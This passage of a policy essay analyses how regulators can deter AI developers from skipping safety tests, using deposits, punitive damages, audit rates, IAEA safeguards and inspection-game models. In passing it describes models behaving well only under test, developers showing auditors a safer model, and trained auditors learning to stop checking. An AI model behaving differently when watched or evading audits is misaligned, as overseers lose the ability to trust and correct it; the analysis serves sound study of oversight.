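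Unreliable software can also make an operator look safe. In one of Chen's experiments, the system rejected about 36% of the Kimi-K2.5 model's attempted actions for bad formatting before it could assess their risk. A policy that counts these failures as safe outcomes rewards the operator for using a model that often fails. Charging a fee whenever a person has to step in can remove that reward.

Insurance may also be unavailable. Bauer describes exclusions that insurers introduced in January 2026 for claims involving generative AI. In Bauer's model, these exclusions leave providers with only their own capital. In an essay for Noema, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil gives the extreme example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to care whether the harm might be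 even larger.

### Deposits in advance

A regulator could instead require a deposit from the developer before the release and keep it if the developer breaks the rule. The developer then couldn't avoid the penalty by spending or hiding its assets before being caught, but it would have to raise the money up front. With $500 million at stake and a 20% chance of detection, the deposit would have to be $130 million. If that money could otherwise earn 5% a year, a one-year deposit would cost the developer $6.5 million, a quarter of the cost of the test.

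*AgentCity* requires a $376,000 deposit for a $100,000 task, partly because a violator who is caught loses only 33% of it. The system has an 80.5% chance of catching a violation, so the expected loss is about $100,000 ($376,000 × 0.805 × 0.33). If a violator who was caught lost the whole deposit, about $124,000 would be enough. An honest agent gets its deposit back, but it must have $376,000 to take on the task.

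Cochinescu suggests that small suppliers who cannot afford a deposit could pool their money and share the risk that another member loses it. Suppose ten firms contribute $13 million each to a $130 million deposit. If one firm's violation forfeited the deposit, the other nine would lose $117 million between them. The firms would therefore have a strong reason to watch one another, but a firm that obeyed the rule could still lose its share.

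Deposits matter most when a violator can easily start again under another name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent that can build up a good reputation, exploit it once, and then return with a new identity or a damaged reputation. If the agent can rebuild its business quickly, losing its reputation does little to deter it. A deposit tied to the value of the work gives the agent more to lose, but it also makes honest work more expensive and can change how much effort the agent puts in.

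### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from events so large that nobody could compensate the victims. He therefore proposes that when a smaller accident occurs, courts add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused.

Suppose a careless release has a 20% chance of causing a small accident and a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $10 million. Punitive damages of $50 million after the small accident would also cost the developer $10 million on average. A developer with $50 million could pay them if the accident did not use up its assets. If the chance of a small accident were only 2%, the damages would have to be $500 million, and the developer would again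 be judgment-proof.

Weil accepts that his proposal can deter large disasters only if smaller, more likely accidents tend to come with them. He is not sure that any politically realistic policy would do much about other large disasters. For example, courts would have nothing to punish beforehand if an AI system behaved well until it could do great damage.

Developers could also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the chance of a catastrophe. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges this danger and proposes that punitive damages depend on how closely the two risks are linked. A court would award high punitive damages if a precaution that halves the chance of the small accident would also halve the chance of the catastrophe, and little or nothing extra if the precaution would leave the catastrophe just as likely. Judges would have to estimate this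 link for an event that has never happened.

In a talk at Harvard College in February 2026, Weil combined punitive damages with strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful, and with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. How much AI governance should depend on such liability is disputed. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) replies to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators have proper rules in place. The worked example partly supports their view at very high stakes, because a regulator can fine a developer for skipping a test even if no accident of any size has occurred.

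### Prison and market bans

Sanctions can include prison as well as fines. Polinsky and Shavell argue that personal criminal liability can be useful even when a company is rich enough to pay its fine. A company can usually do no more to an employee than cut their pay or dismiss them, which may not deter a manager who expects a large bonus for releasing an AI system early. Prison can also deter someone whose savings are too small for a fine to matter. Because prison is expensive for the state, Polinsky and Shavell would use fines to their limit first. Prosecutors may also decide not to charge individuals. Auriol and colleagues cite research on US cases in which companies settled out of court and the individuals involved typically faced no charges.

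A cap on fines doesn't limit what a developer can lose through a ban from the market. If a ban would cost the developer $400 million, a 20% chance of detection creates an expected loss of $80 million, enough to ensure testing at stakes of up to $1.58 billion.

A ban also stops the developer from doing further harm. Polinsky and Shavell note that when a sanction serves this purpose, its severity should not depend on the chance of detection. The state should exclude a party when the harm it would go on to cause, minus its benefits, exceeds the cost of keeping it out, and otherwise leave it alone.

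Customers also lose when a large developer leaves the market, so the regulator may be reluctant to carry out its threat. If the developer thinks it has only a 25% chance of being banned, and expects a $50 million fine otherwise, deterrence drops from $80 million to $27.5 million. The developer would then test only up to stakes of $530 million.

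## Raising detection with harm: how often, how deep and how soon

When fines have reached their maximum and nobody believes the threat of a ban, a regulator can keep deterrence in line with the stakes mainly by catching more violators. It can audit more often, make each audit more thorough, or find violations sooner.

### How often and how thoroughly to audit

Audit frequency, *a*, is the chance that the regulator audits a given release during one audit cycle, such as a year. Audit power, *d*, is the chance that one audit finds and proves a violation that is there. In one cycle, the regulator catches a violator with probability ad. Putting ad in place of p in the condition pF + K ≥ V gives the lowest frequency that deters:

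a = (V − K) / (dF).

The table applies this to the worked example, with a fine of $50 million and free concealment.

| Stakes | Cost of the test | Required frequency if d = 40% | Required frequency if d = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2 million | 10% | 5% |
| $80 million | $5 million | 25% | 12.5% |
| $200 million | $11 million | 55% | 27.5% |
| $380 million | $20 million | 100% | 50% |
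| $780 million | $40 million | Not possible | 100% |

Within one cycle, the chance of catching a violator (p) can never exceed the audit's power (d). An audit with a power of 15% catches 7.5% of violators if the regulator audits half of all releases, and 15% if it audits all of them. When every release is audited, the $50 million fine deters violations at stakes of up to $130 million. To deter them at higher stakes, the regulator needs a better audit.

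Better audits cost more, so they are not always the right choice. If an audit with 40% power costs $500,000 and one with 80% power costs $1.2 million, then at stakes of $200 million the weaker audit costs an average of $275,000 per release and the stronger one $330,000. The weaker audit remains cheaper until the stakes reach $380 million, where it stops working.

### When repeated audits help

Faked test results stay in a developer's files, so a violation that escapes this year's audit may come to light next year. After n independent cycles, the chance that the regulator has found it is

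1 − (1 − ad)ⁿ.

If the chance of detection in each cycle, ad, is 10%, the chance of being caught at least once is 41% after five cycles, 65% after ten and 90% after 22. A fine that may be years away will worry the developer less. If the developer discounts future losses by 10% a year, and a $50 million fine has a 10% chance of arriving each year until it does, the fine is equivalent to losing $25 million today.

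The formula also assumes that each audit has an independent chance of finding the violation. An average power of 40% could mean that every violation has a 40% chance of being found in each audit, in which case five audits find 92% of violations. But it could also mean that the method cannot detect half of all violations and finds 80% of the rest. The first audit would still find 40%, but five audits would find only about 50%, and further audits would find almost nothing more.

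A regulator can look for such a blind spot by auditing the same releases twice. The second audit should find another 24% of all violations if the audits are independent, but it finds another 8% with the blind spot.

Audits share blind spots when they rely on the same documents, testing software or staff. They can also share one when the model behaves well only during tests. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, warns that passing a test may then be a sign of deception. A second audit is therefore more useful if different people do it with a different method. In a pilot review of ten research papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With such a small sample, the true share of papers that cite any of these could be as high as 28%.

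### Finding a violation before the harm

A late fine can still deter violations, but it cannot undo the damage. If a regulator has a 10% chance each month of finding a skipped test, it has a 72% chance of finding it within a year. But if the untested model could help someone release a pathogen two months after launch, the regulator has only a 19% chance of finding the skipped test by then.

Gan's model of two countries that agree to pause AI development includes such a deadline. A secret advance pays off unless the other country discovers it within a window of w months. If discoveries arrive at random, at an average rate of m a month, the chance of at least one within the window is

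1 − e^(−mw).

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it advances undetected, and 1.0 if the other country finds out in time and restarts its own program. If the chance of timely discovery is q, a secret advance is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average, which is no better than keeping the agreement once q reaches about 32%. Over a 12-month window, a 32% chance of discovery corresponds to the 0.032 findings a month mentioned earlier, or one every 31 months on average.

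Only the product of m and w matters, so halving the window to six months doubles the required rate to about 0.064. In another of Gan's examples, the country that is behind has as much computing power as the leader. It needs only 4.4 months to catch up, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the 12-month case.

Responding also takes up part of the window. If restarting a program takes two months, inspectors have to deliver their finding two months earlier, and the agreement lasts until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. A fixed deadline for inspectors can also become useless. Twelve months into the pause, the window has shrunk to 8.6 months, so a finding that takes ten months would come after the other country had pulled ahead.

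### Deterring violations and stopping them

A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a country that weighs its payoffs as Gan assumes, but a country that advances anyway still has a 68% chance of success. To keep that chance at or below a tolerated level β, findings must occur at a rate of at least ln(1/β)/w.

| Tolerated chance of success | Findings needed per month, with a 12-month window | Compared with the rate that deters |
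|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.032 | The same |
| 50% | 0.058 | 1.8 times |
| 10% | 0.19 | 6 times |
| 1% | 0.38 | 12 times |

In Gan's model, countries are willing to support detection at a rate of 0.056 findings a month, but a secret advance would still have a 51% chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10% would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2 in the model's units, more than three times the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

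Developers may also break a rule even when the likely penalty outweighs the gain. A developer may misjudge the chance of detection, or a manager may skip a test without telling the company. Raising the fine does little to prevent such violations. If the stakes are high, the regulator has to catch nearly all of them.

For example, suppose 5% of developers skip the test whatever the penalty, and skipping it creates a 10% chance of the harm. If the regulator tolerates $10,000 of expected harm per release, it can miss 20% of these violations at stakes of $10 million, 2% at $100 million and 0.2% at $1 billion. If audits are independent, take place before any harm occurs and each has an 80% chance of catching a violation, the regulator needs one, three and four audits of every release, respectively.

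The number of audits needed rises slowly with the stakes because each audit catches four-fifths of the violations that earlier ones missed. But if 5% of violations cannot be detected by any audit, the regulator cannot meet its target when the stakes exceed $40 million, however many audits it runs.

### How nuclear inspectors set their targets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and it has long adjusted its inspections to how dangerous the material is. It measures material in "significant quantities". The 2022 edition of the IAEA *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The agency also estimates how long it would take to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon. The 2001 edition, since replaced, sets a target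 time for detecting a sudden diversion of each kind of material.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Detection target in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
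| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The 2001 targets applied to countries where the agency had not yet concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear activity. It could allow more time in other countries.

The agency plans how often to check separately from how intensively to check, and intensity corresponds to audit power. In 2001 it designed its sampling for either a "high" detection probability of 90% or a "low" one of 20%. If a country had replaced one in ten items in a large store with dummies, inspectors would need to check 22 random items for a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy, and three for a chance of at least 20%. The agency usually kept the chance of a false alarm at 5% or below, to limit how many apparent losses it had to investigate.

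Making weapon parts from metal takes 7 to 10 days, which is much shorter than the gap between monthly inspections, although a country would also need time to move the material and assemble the weapon. If inspectors came on the first of every month, a country could take the metal on the second and have the parts ready before the inspectors returned. If they came at random, once a month on average, there would be a 28% chance of an inspection within ten days of the country taking the metal.

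The 2022 glossary describes a system that supports random visits. The operator of a fuel plant might send data on its activities to a secure electronic mailbox every day, and inspectors can arrive at short notice. The operator has to commit to its figures before it knows whether anyone will check them.

The agency also adjusts its work to each country, based on six factors that include the country's nuclear capabilities, the quality of its accounting system and how well it cooperates (IAEA, 2014). The agency studies the technical routes to a weapon without judging whether the country intends to take them. In the same document, it reports that the number of facilities under inspection was growing faster than its resources, and that it would keep concentrating on material that could readily be made into weapons.

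The agency has not always met these targets, and the targets also have critics. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier argument that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large. It also calculates that further enriching one significant quantity of 20% enriched uranium would yield about three significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium.

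*The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) describes a disagreement over whether the IAEA should try to detect diversions faster or to detect smaller ones. In 2000, the agency fully met its quantity goal at 88% of the 276 facilities with material that could be used directly in weapons, and met its timeliness goals at 85%, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2017).

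### What carries over to AI

An AI regulator could also inspect more often when a violation could lead to harm sooner, and more thoroughly when it could do more harm. A finished model that anyone could misuse tomorrow would need more frequent checks than one that still needs months of training. Daily deposits of test records would work much like the IAEA's mailbox. The IAEA's glossary also describes a trick in which a plant borrows material from another plant while inspectors are present. An AI developer could do something similar by showing auditors a safer model than the one it sells.

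The measurements are harder to apply to AI. Taking 8 kg of plutonium from a store leaves the store 8 kg short, but copying an AI model leaves the original in place. There is also no agreed threshold, on any measure, at which a model becomes dangerous. The IAEA's estimates of how long it takes to make weapon parts were the same in 2022 as in 2001, while Gan's window shrinks by more than half in two years because computing power keeps growing.

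Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to nuclear material. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how countries could oversee projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the declared uses of the chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, including in hidden data centres. Even a perfect check would not show that the rules prevent the harm.

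Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, and two use external devices that record network traffic or physical signals such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. The researchers expect that violators could get around the technical layers until there is much more research.

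Whistleblower programs and interviews need little preparation, but it is unclear how well they work. If each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, and their chances were independent, there would be a 75% chance that at least one would expose it. But both may fail if everyone involved is loyal to the developer. If they always failed together, the chance would still be 50%.

### Choosing which developers to audit

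A regulator with a limited budget can save a lot by auditing according to risk. In the next table, the regulator oversees 100 releases a year, uses the $1.2 million audit with 80% power, and imposes a fine of $50 million.

| Stakes | Releases per year | Required frequency | Audits per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 80 | 5% | 4.0 |
| $80 million | 15 | 12.5% | 1.9 |
| $200 million | 5 | 27.5% | 1.4 |

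On average, the regulator needs about 7.25 audits a year, which cost $8.7 million. If it had to audit every release at the same rate, deterring the most dangerous violations would take 27.5 audits and cost $33 million. Spreading 7.25 audits evenly across releases would deter only violations with stakes of up to $38 million.

The regulator could save more by leaving out the least dangerous group, for which the test costs as much as the harm it prevents. Auditing only the other two groups takes 3.25 audits and costs $3.9 million.

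The audit rate needed depends on a company's assets as well as the stakes. At stakes of $20 million, the regulator has to audit 25% of the time, instead of 5%, if a start-up could pay only $10 million. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a single audit rate first deters those who would lose most if caught, and that deterring those with little to lose may cost too much. In their model, it is best to eliminate cheating completely only when audits cost almost nothing, so some remaining cheating is not evidence that the audits have failed.

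Developers can also respond to what auditors examine. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models a developer that spends its safety budget to reduce what auditors will find rather than to reduce harm. Suppose auditors spend 80% of their time on cyberattacks and 20% on biological weapons. If $1 million of safety work would prevent $10 million of expected harm from cyberattacks or $30 million from biological weapons, the developer will spend it on cyberattacks, because 80% of $10 million is more than 20% of $30 million. The auditors could reverse that choice by spending more than 25% of their time on biological weapons.

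Some random audits are useful even when the regulator knows a lot about risk. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether an AI company's staff understand the research that AI systems produce for them. If 10% of projects would fail such a check, 29 random audits give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, but it takes 299 if only 1% would fail. When failures are rare, the paper therefore suggests choosing which projects to audit based on warning signs, such as automated evidence that nobody reviewed the work. It would keep some audits random to show whether understanding is getting better or worse over time.

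Employees can provide warning signs that the company does not control. But if an audit always followed a complaint, the company would know that someone had complained. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) proposes a way to choose audit targets that makes individual reports hard to infer. It protects employees by adding random noise to the choice, so auditors sometimes investigate the wrong target. If the reports favor one target over every other by four standard deviations of the noise, the chance of choosing a different one is at most 4.4% with 20 possible targets and 47% with 200.

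### When developers report their own stakes

Risk-based audits give developers a reason to understate their stakes. In the example, a developer whose model has stakes of $200 million could declare $20 million. It would then run a $2 million test instead of an $11 million one, and its chance of an audit would drop from 27.5% to 5%.

Della Penna warns that if a developer's report can change its chance of being audited, the developer will misreport where audits are unlikely. One solution is to base the audit rate on information the developer does not supply, such as a chip seller's records or the number of customers.

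An AI regulator can also check the declarations themselves. Economists call this costly state verification, after a 1979 paper by Robert Townsend about contracts in which one party sees the outcome and the other has to pay to check it. A lender, for example, can save money by checking a borrower's accounts only when the borrower claims to be unable to repay. For the regulator, the suspicious claim is that a model is harmless, so it should check declarations of low stakes, even though it audits the safety tests of high-stakes models more often.

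Ertemel (2026), in *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards*, studies people who may exaggerate their claims to a limited fund. An audit always reveals the truth, and anyone caught pays a sanction and loses the gain. The earlier condition for violators who lose their gain then gives a minimum audit probability of

gain / (gain + sanction).

A developer that declares $20 million instead of $200 million gains $9 million, so with a $50 million fine, the regulator has to check 15% of the lowest declarations to deter this. Declaring $80 million gains the developer $6 million, so the regulator has to check 11% of the middle declarations. If all developers report honestly, the regulator makes about 14 checks a year. At $100,000 each, these checks bring the total cost of risk-based enforcement to about $10.1 million, still less than a third of the cost of auditing everyone at the same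 rate.

These calculations assume that the regulator carries out the checks it announces, although it may be tempted to skip them once developers comply. In a 1989 paper on optimal auditing, Mookherjee and Png found that if the audited party dislikes risk, random checks are better than guaranteed ones, and that anyone a check shows to be honest should be rewarded. An AI regulator could, for example, refund part of a developer's licence fee when a check confirms its declaration.

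Ertemel also finds that auditing rivals together can remove the gain from exaggerating. In one example, two people are each entitled to 1, but both claim 3 from a fund of 4. Without an audit, each receives 2. If the authority catches only one of them, the other receives 3, and anyone caught ends up with 0 after the sanction. When the authority audits each person independently half the time, exaggerating pays 1.25 on average, compared with 1 for an honest claim. When it audits both or neither with equal probability, the average number of audits is the same, but exaggerating pays only 1 on average. Two AI developers competing for the same customers could be in a similar position, because a developer that escapes detection gains more if the regulator catches its rival.

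## How overseers and violators adjust to each other

So far we have assumed that the regulator chooses an audit rate and keeps to it. But once every developer runs its tests, audits find nothing, and a regulator with a tight budget has a reason to cut back on auditing. Developers that notice the cuts then have a reason to start skipping tests again.

### The inspection game

Game theorists model this situation as an inspection game. In the worked example at stakes of $80 million, a developer that skips the test saves *g*, the $5 million that the test costs, and risks *F*, the $50 million fine. The regulator pays *c*, say $500,000, for each audit and gains *b*, say $5 million, from each violation it catches. That gain could be public credit, a larger budget or harm prevented. Hiding a skipped test costs the developer nothing, an audit always finds it, and each side chooses without knowing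 the other's choice.

If developers always test, the regulator does best to stop auditing. If the regulator never audits, developers do best to skip the test, which makes audits worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is a pair of rates at which neither side gains by changing its own. Developers are indifferent between testing and skipping when the audit rate times F equals g. The regulator is indifferent between auditing and staying at home when the violation rate times b equals c. This gives

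audit rate = g/F, and violation rate = c/b.

In this example, the audit rate and the violation rate are both 10%. The audit rate depends only on the developers' payoffs, and the violation rate depends only on the regulator's.

| Change | Audit rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Fine doubles to $100 million | 5% | 10% |
| Cost of the test halves to $2.5 million | 5% | 10% |
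| Cost of an audit halves to $250,000 | 10% | 5% |
| Value of a catch doubles to $10 million | 10% | 5% |

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, derived this result for a game between police and drivers. When the fine for speeding goes up, drivers slow down at first. The police then see fewer speeders and patrol less, until drivers speed as often as before. Tsebelis thinks Becker and his followers overlook this because they treat the police like the weather, as something that doesn't respond to what people do. He calls this mistake the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy".

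A larger fine still saves the regulator money. In the example, doubling the fine cuts audit spending from $50,000 to $25,000 per release. But Tsebelis concludes that the way to reduce violations is to change the monitoring agency's payoffs, and he applies this to regulated industries as well as to drivers.

As indirect evidence, he cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. That finding is weak support, because poor data could also hide a real effect.

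### What happens as the stakes rise

In the next table, the fine stays at $50 million and skipping a test creates a 10% chance of the harm. The expected harm is an average over all releases, before subtracting any harm that audits prevent.

| Stakes | Audit rate | Violation rate if a catch is worth $5 million | Expected harm per release | Violation rate if a catch is worth 10% of the stakes | Expected harm per release |
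|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 4% | 10% | $200,000 | 25% | $500,000 |
| $80 million | 10% | 10% | $800,000 | 6.25% | $500,000 |
| $200 million | 22% | 10% | $2 million | 2.5% | $500,000 |
| $400 million | 42% | 10% | $4 million | 1.25% | $500,000 |

When a test becomes more expensive, more developers are tempted to skip it. The regulator responds by auditing just enough to make developers indifferent again between testing and skipping. Deterrence therefore rises with the cost of testing, as the slope condition requires, without any change in the law. But if catching a violator is always worth $5 million to the regulator, a tenth of developers skip the test at every level of stakes, so the expected harm grows in proportion to the stakes.

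Violations become rarer only if the regulator has more to lose from missing a dangerous one. If a catch is worth the full expected harm to the regulator, which is 10% of the stakes, the violation rate halves each time the stakes double. If officials face the same mild criticism for missing a huge violation as for missing a small one, the regulator has no extra incentive to catch the huge one. If auditing the more dangerous models also costs $1.2 million and a catch is still worth $5 million, the violation rate rises to 24%.

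### Committing to an audit rate

The regulator can change the outcome by committing to an audit rate in advance. Suppose a law requires it to audit a random 11% of releases at stakes of $80 million. Skipping the test then has an expected cost of $5.5 million, so every developer runs it. Without the law, the regulator audits almost as many releases in equilibrium, yet a tenth of developers skip the test. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this arrangement leadership because the inspector announces and commits to a strategy before the other side acts.

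Tsebelis claims that his result also holds when one side moves first. He argues that if the police patrol more than the equilibrium rate, drivers stop speeding, and the police then want to patrol less. A binding commitment prevents the police from cutting back. It also makes fines useful again, because with a $100 million fine the law would need to require audits of only 5.5% of releases.

The commitment is hard to keep through years in which audits find nothing. Paying for a year of audits in advance helps, because the regulator then saves nothing by cancelling one, so c is effectively zero. Useful information from audits also helps. If each audit gives the regulator $400,000 worth of information about new models, its net cost is $100,000, and the violation rate falls from 10% to 2% even without a commitment.

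Commitment works only if developers know about it. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) model a regulator that checks whether companies remove personal data from trained models on request. They prove that inspections are more cost-effective when the regulator discloses beforehand how intensive they will be. In their experiments, disclosure could benefit the companies too.

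Lin and colleagues also find that the regulator may inspect less as deletion requests increase, because companies then remove the data less thoroughly and each violation becomes easier to detect. Higher stakes would likewise allow fewer audits of AI developers if more dangerous violations were also easier to detect, but an invented test result is not necessarily easier to spot when the stakes are higher.

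### Objections to the paradox

Critics replied to Tsebelis in the same journal, in *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (1990). William Bianco argues that police and public play the game repeatedly, and Peter Ordeshook objects to reducing enforcement to two players. In *Penalty and Crime* (1993), Tsebelis answers with two more models, one in which each side is unsure of the other's payoffs and one with more than two options. Both lead to his original conclusion, although he acknowledges rival models that do not.

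Repeated interaction can matter because it may let an inspector build a reputation for checking. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) models an inspector who may be the kind that always checks. The other party cheats only when it thinks the inspector is unlikely enough to be that kind, so inspections discourage later cheating. Fewer inspections are necessary when both sides care more about the future.

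This reputation is fragile, however, because inspections in Lukyanov's model are public, and an inspector who skips one reveals that it does not always check. Inspections also taper off as the inspected party builds an honest record, which is risky if a developer's models are becoming more dangerous.

A simpler objection is that the paradox requires every audit to cost the same. If specialists are scarce, each extra audit costs more than the last. Suppose one more audit costs $300,000 plus $20,000 for every percentage point of releases that the regulator already audits. At a 10% audit rate, one more costs $500,000, as before. If the fine doubles, the audit rate falls to 5%, one more audit costs $400,000, and the violation rate drops from 10% to 8%. Larger fines now reduce violations, though by much less than Becker's approach predicts.

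Scarce specialists also make rising stakes more dangerous. With the fine back at $50 million and stakes of $200 million, the regulator has to audit 22% of releases. One more audit then costs $740,000, and the violation rate rises to almost 15%.

The regulator's gain from a catch, b, may also depend on the fine. If the regulator keeps a tenth of the fines it collects, doubling the fine doubles b and halves the violation rate. The adjustment also takes time, and Tsebelis accepts that a larger fine can reduce violations in the short run. That could last years if a legislature rarely revisits the audit budget.

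### A solver and an auditor in training

Agarwal and colleagues apply the inspection game to their solver and auditor models. The auditor earns r_catch for exposing a bad answer, pays r_audit for every check, and loses a further r_fp if the answer turns out to be good. In equilibrium,

audit rate = Ω/(r_A − r_M), and
rate of bad answers = (r_audit + r_fp)/(r_catch + r_fp).

For example, suppose the solver gains 1 from misbehaving and loses 5 if the auditor exposes it. The auditor gains 9 from a catch, loses 1 for each check and loses another 1 for each false alarm. The auditor then checks 20% of answers, and 20% of answers are bad. Doubling the solver's loss to 10 halves the audit rate but leaves the rate of bad answers at 20%. Removing the auditor's loss for false alarms lowers the rate of bad answers to 11%, because the auditor is then more willing to check.

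Tsebelis argues that two sides who keep switching to whichever option benefits them more end up at the equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues point out that models in training do not generally settle there. They see this as an opportunity, because models change gradually and a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards might hold them near the best outcome, in which the solver behaves well and the auditor rarely needs to check. Fixed rewards cannot keep them there, because an auditor that never catches anything learns to stop checking.

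To test this, they trained two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one as a solver and the other as an auditor. The solver either wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor either let the program pass or wrote a test meant to make it fail. After each of 80 rounds of training, the controller chose one of eight sets of rewards. It favoured sets that had worked well on separate problems, but still tried those whose effects were uncertain.

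The share of all responses that were incorrect programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. It ended at about 60% under two fixed sets of rewards and at 62.2% when the solver trained alone. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of 400 programming tasks, the share was 56.75% with the controller and 84% with a fixed reward for correct programs.

Part of this improvement came from declining to answer. On LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with the controller solved fewer tasks overall than the one trained with the fixed reward, which solved at most 16%. The controller-trained solver must therefore have left more than a quarter of the tasks unanswered or unfinished. It did worse there than the original model by the researchers' scoring, which gives little credit for declining. Each method had only one training run.

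The experiment supports adjusting rewards during training, at least for programs that a computer can check. It compares whole sets of rewards, so it does not isolate how a larger penalty affects auditing.

### When firms redesign a violation after detection

A violator that is caught can also change its method. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) study a regulator that commits to a detection technology and a firm that can respond to a sanction by paying to redesign its violation. The regulator then has to detect the new version from scratch. When sanctions are limited, their model has three equilibria: the firm complies from the start, it violates at first but stops once the regulator recognizes the violation, or it keeps redesigning.

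In a simplified example, a firm earns $1 million a month from a violation, pays a $4 million fine when the regulator catches it, and can then spend $1 million on a new version of the violation. If the monthly chance of detection is 10%, each version lasts ten months on average and earns $10 million. That is more than the $5 million needed for the fine and the redesign, so the firm keeps violating.

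| Monthly chance of detection | Average life of a version | What the firm does | Harmful months | Cases for the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 months | Keeps redesigning | 12 a year | 0.6 a year |
| 10% | 10 months | Keeps redesigning | 12 a year | 1.2 a year |
| 18% | 5.6 months | Keeps redesigning | 12 a year | 2.2 a year |
| 22% | 4.5 months | Violates once, then stops | 4.5 in total | 1 in total |
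| 26% | 3.8 months | Complies | None | None |

Raising the chance of detection from 5% to 18% more than triples the regulator's caseload without reducing the months of harm. The firm stops redesigning only when that chance passes 20%, and it complies from the start at 25%. Jin and colleagues likewise find that below a threshold, more monitoring may add work for the regulator without reducing total harm.

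Under the slope condition, deterrence rises gradually with investment in detection. With a $50 million fine, raising the chance of detection from 10% to 12% extends testing from stakes of up to $80 million to stakes of up to $100 million, so even a small investment deters some developers. Against a firm that redesigns, investment may achieve nothing until it is large enough.

Higher stakes can raise the threshold. If the violation earns $2 million a month and the fine cannot rise, the firm keeps redesigning until detection reaches 40%. A regulator could steadily improve its monitoring for years and still remain below the threshold as the stakes grow. Cheaper redesigns also raise the threshold. In the original example, AI tools that cut the redesign cost to $200,000 would raise it from 20% to almost 24%, consistent with Jin and colleagues' finding that a firm's own use of AI makes it harder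 to deter.

*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* distinguishes detecting a violation from recognizing a new pattern of conduct, and argues that enforcement depends on how quickly agencies learn such patterns. For instance, an AI developer banned from narrowing a safety test in one way might find another way that has the same effect. A rule that covers the effect would make switching methods useless, provided the regulator could prove the effect.

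A shortage of human reviewers may also limit what better monitoring achieves. For example, a monitor might check 1,000 AI systems, 20 of which break the rules, and flag 90% of the violators and 5% of the others, or 67 systems in all. If staff can review only 30 of these, chosen at random, they will find about eight violators. Flagging every violator would raise this to only about nine. If the monitor instead still flagged 90% of the violators but only 1% of the others, it would flag about 28 systems, and staff could review them all and find 18 violators. Jin and colleagues stress that false positives can matter as much as the strength of detection when reviewers are scarce.

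### Meeting the visible requirement

Some firms do little beyond what an overseer can see. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor that chooses how much to document its system and how much to reduce its risks, and a customer that can monitor the system after buying it. The vendor documents only as much as buyers require, because further transparency costs money and makes a penalty more likely. It reduces risks only as far as the threat of penalties makes worthwhile.

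If switching to another vendor is expensive, the customer gains little from discovering a problem and monitors less. The vendor then has less to fear and does less to prevent harm. In one example, the system causes harm 60% of the time if the vendor does nothing. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the vendor's efforts lower this to 37%. Easier switching lowers it to 27%. Adding strong independent audits eliminates the harm, and in this example they would do so even if switching remained expensive. An overseer who looked only at the vendor's documentation could not distinguish the three cases, because it is the same in each.

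These numbers are illustrative. The model also bears on Tsebelis's paradox. When penalties rise, the customer monitors less, just as Tsebelis's police patrol less, but the vendor still ends up more careful than before. Each additional unit of monitoring costs the customer more than the last, so the customer cuts back gradually, much as the regulator with scarce specialists did.

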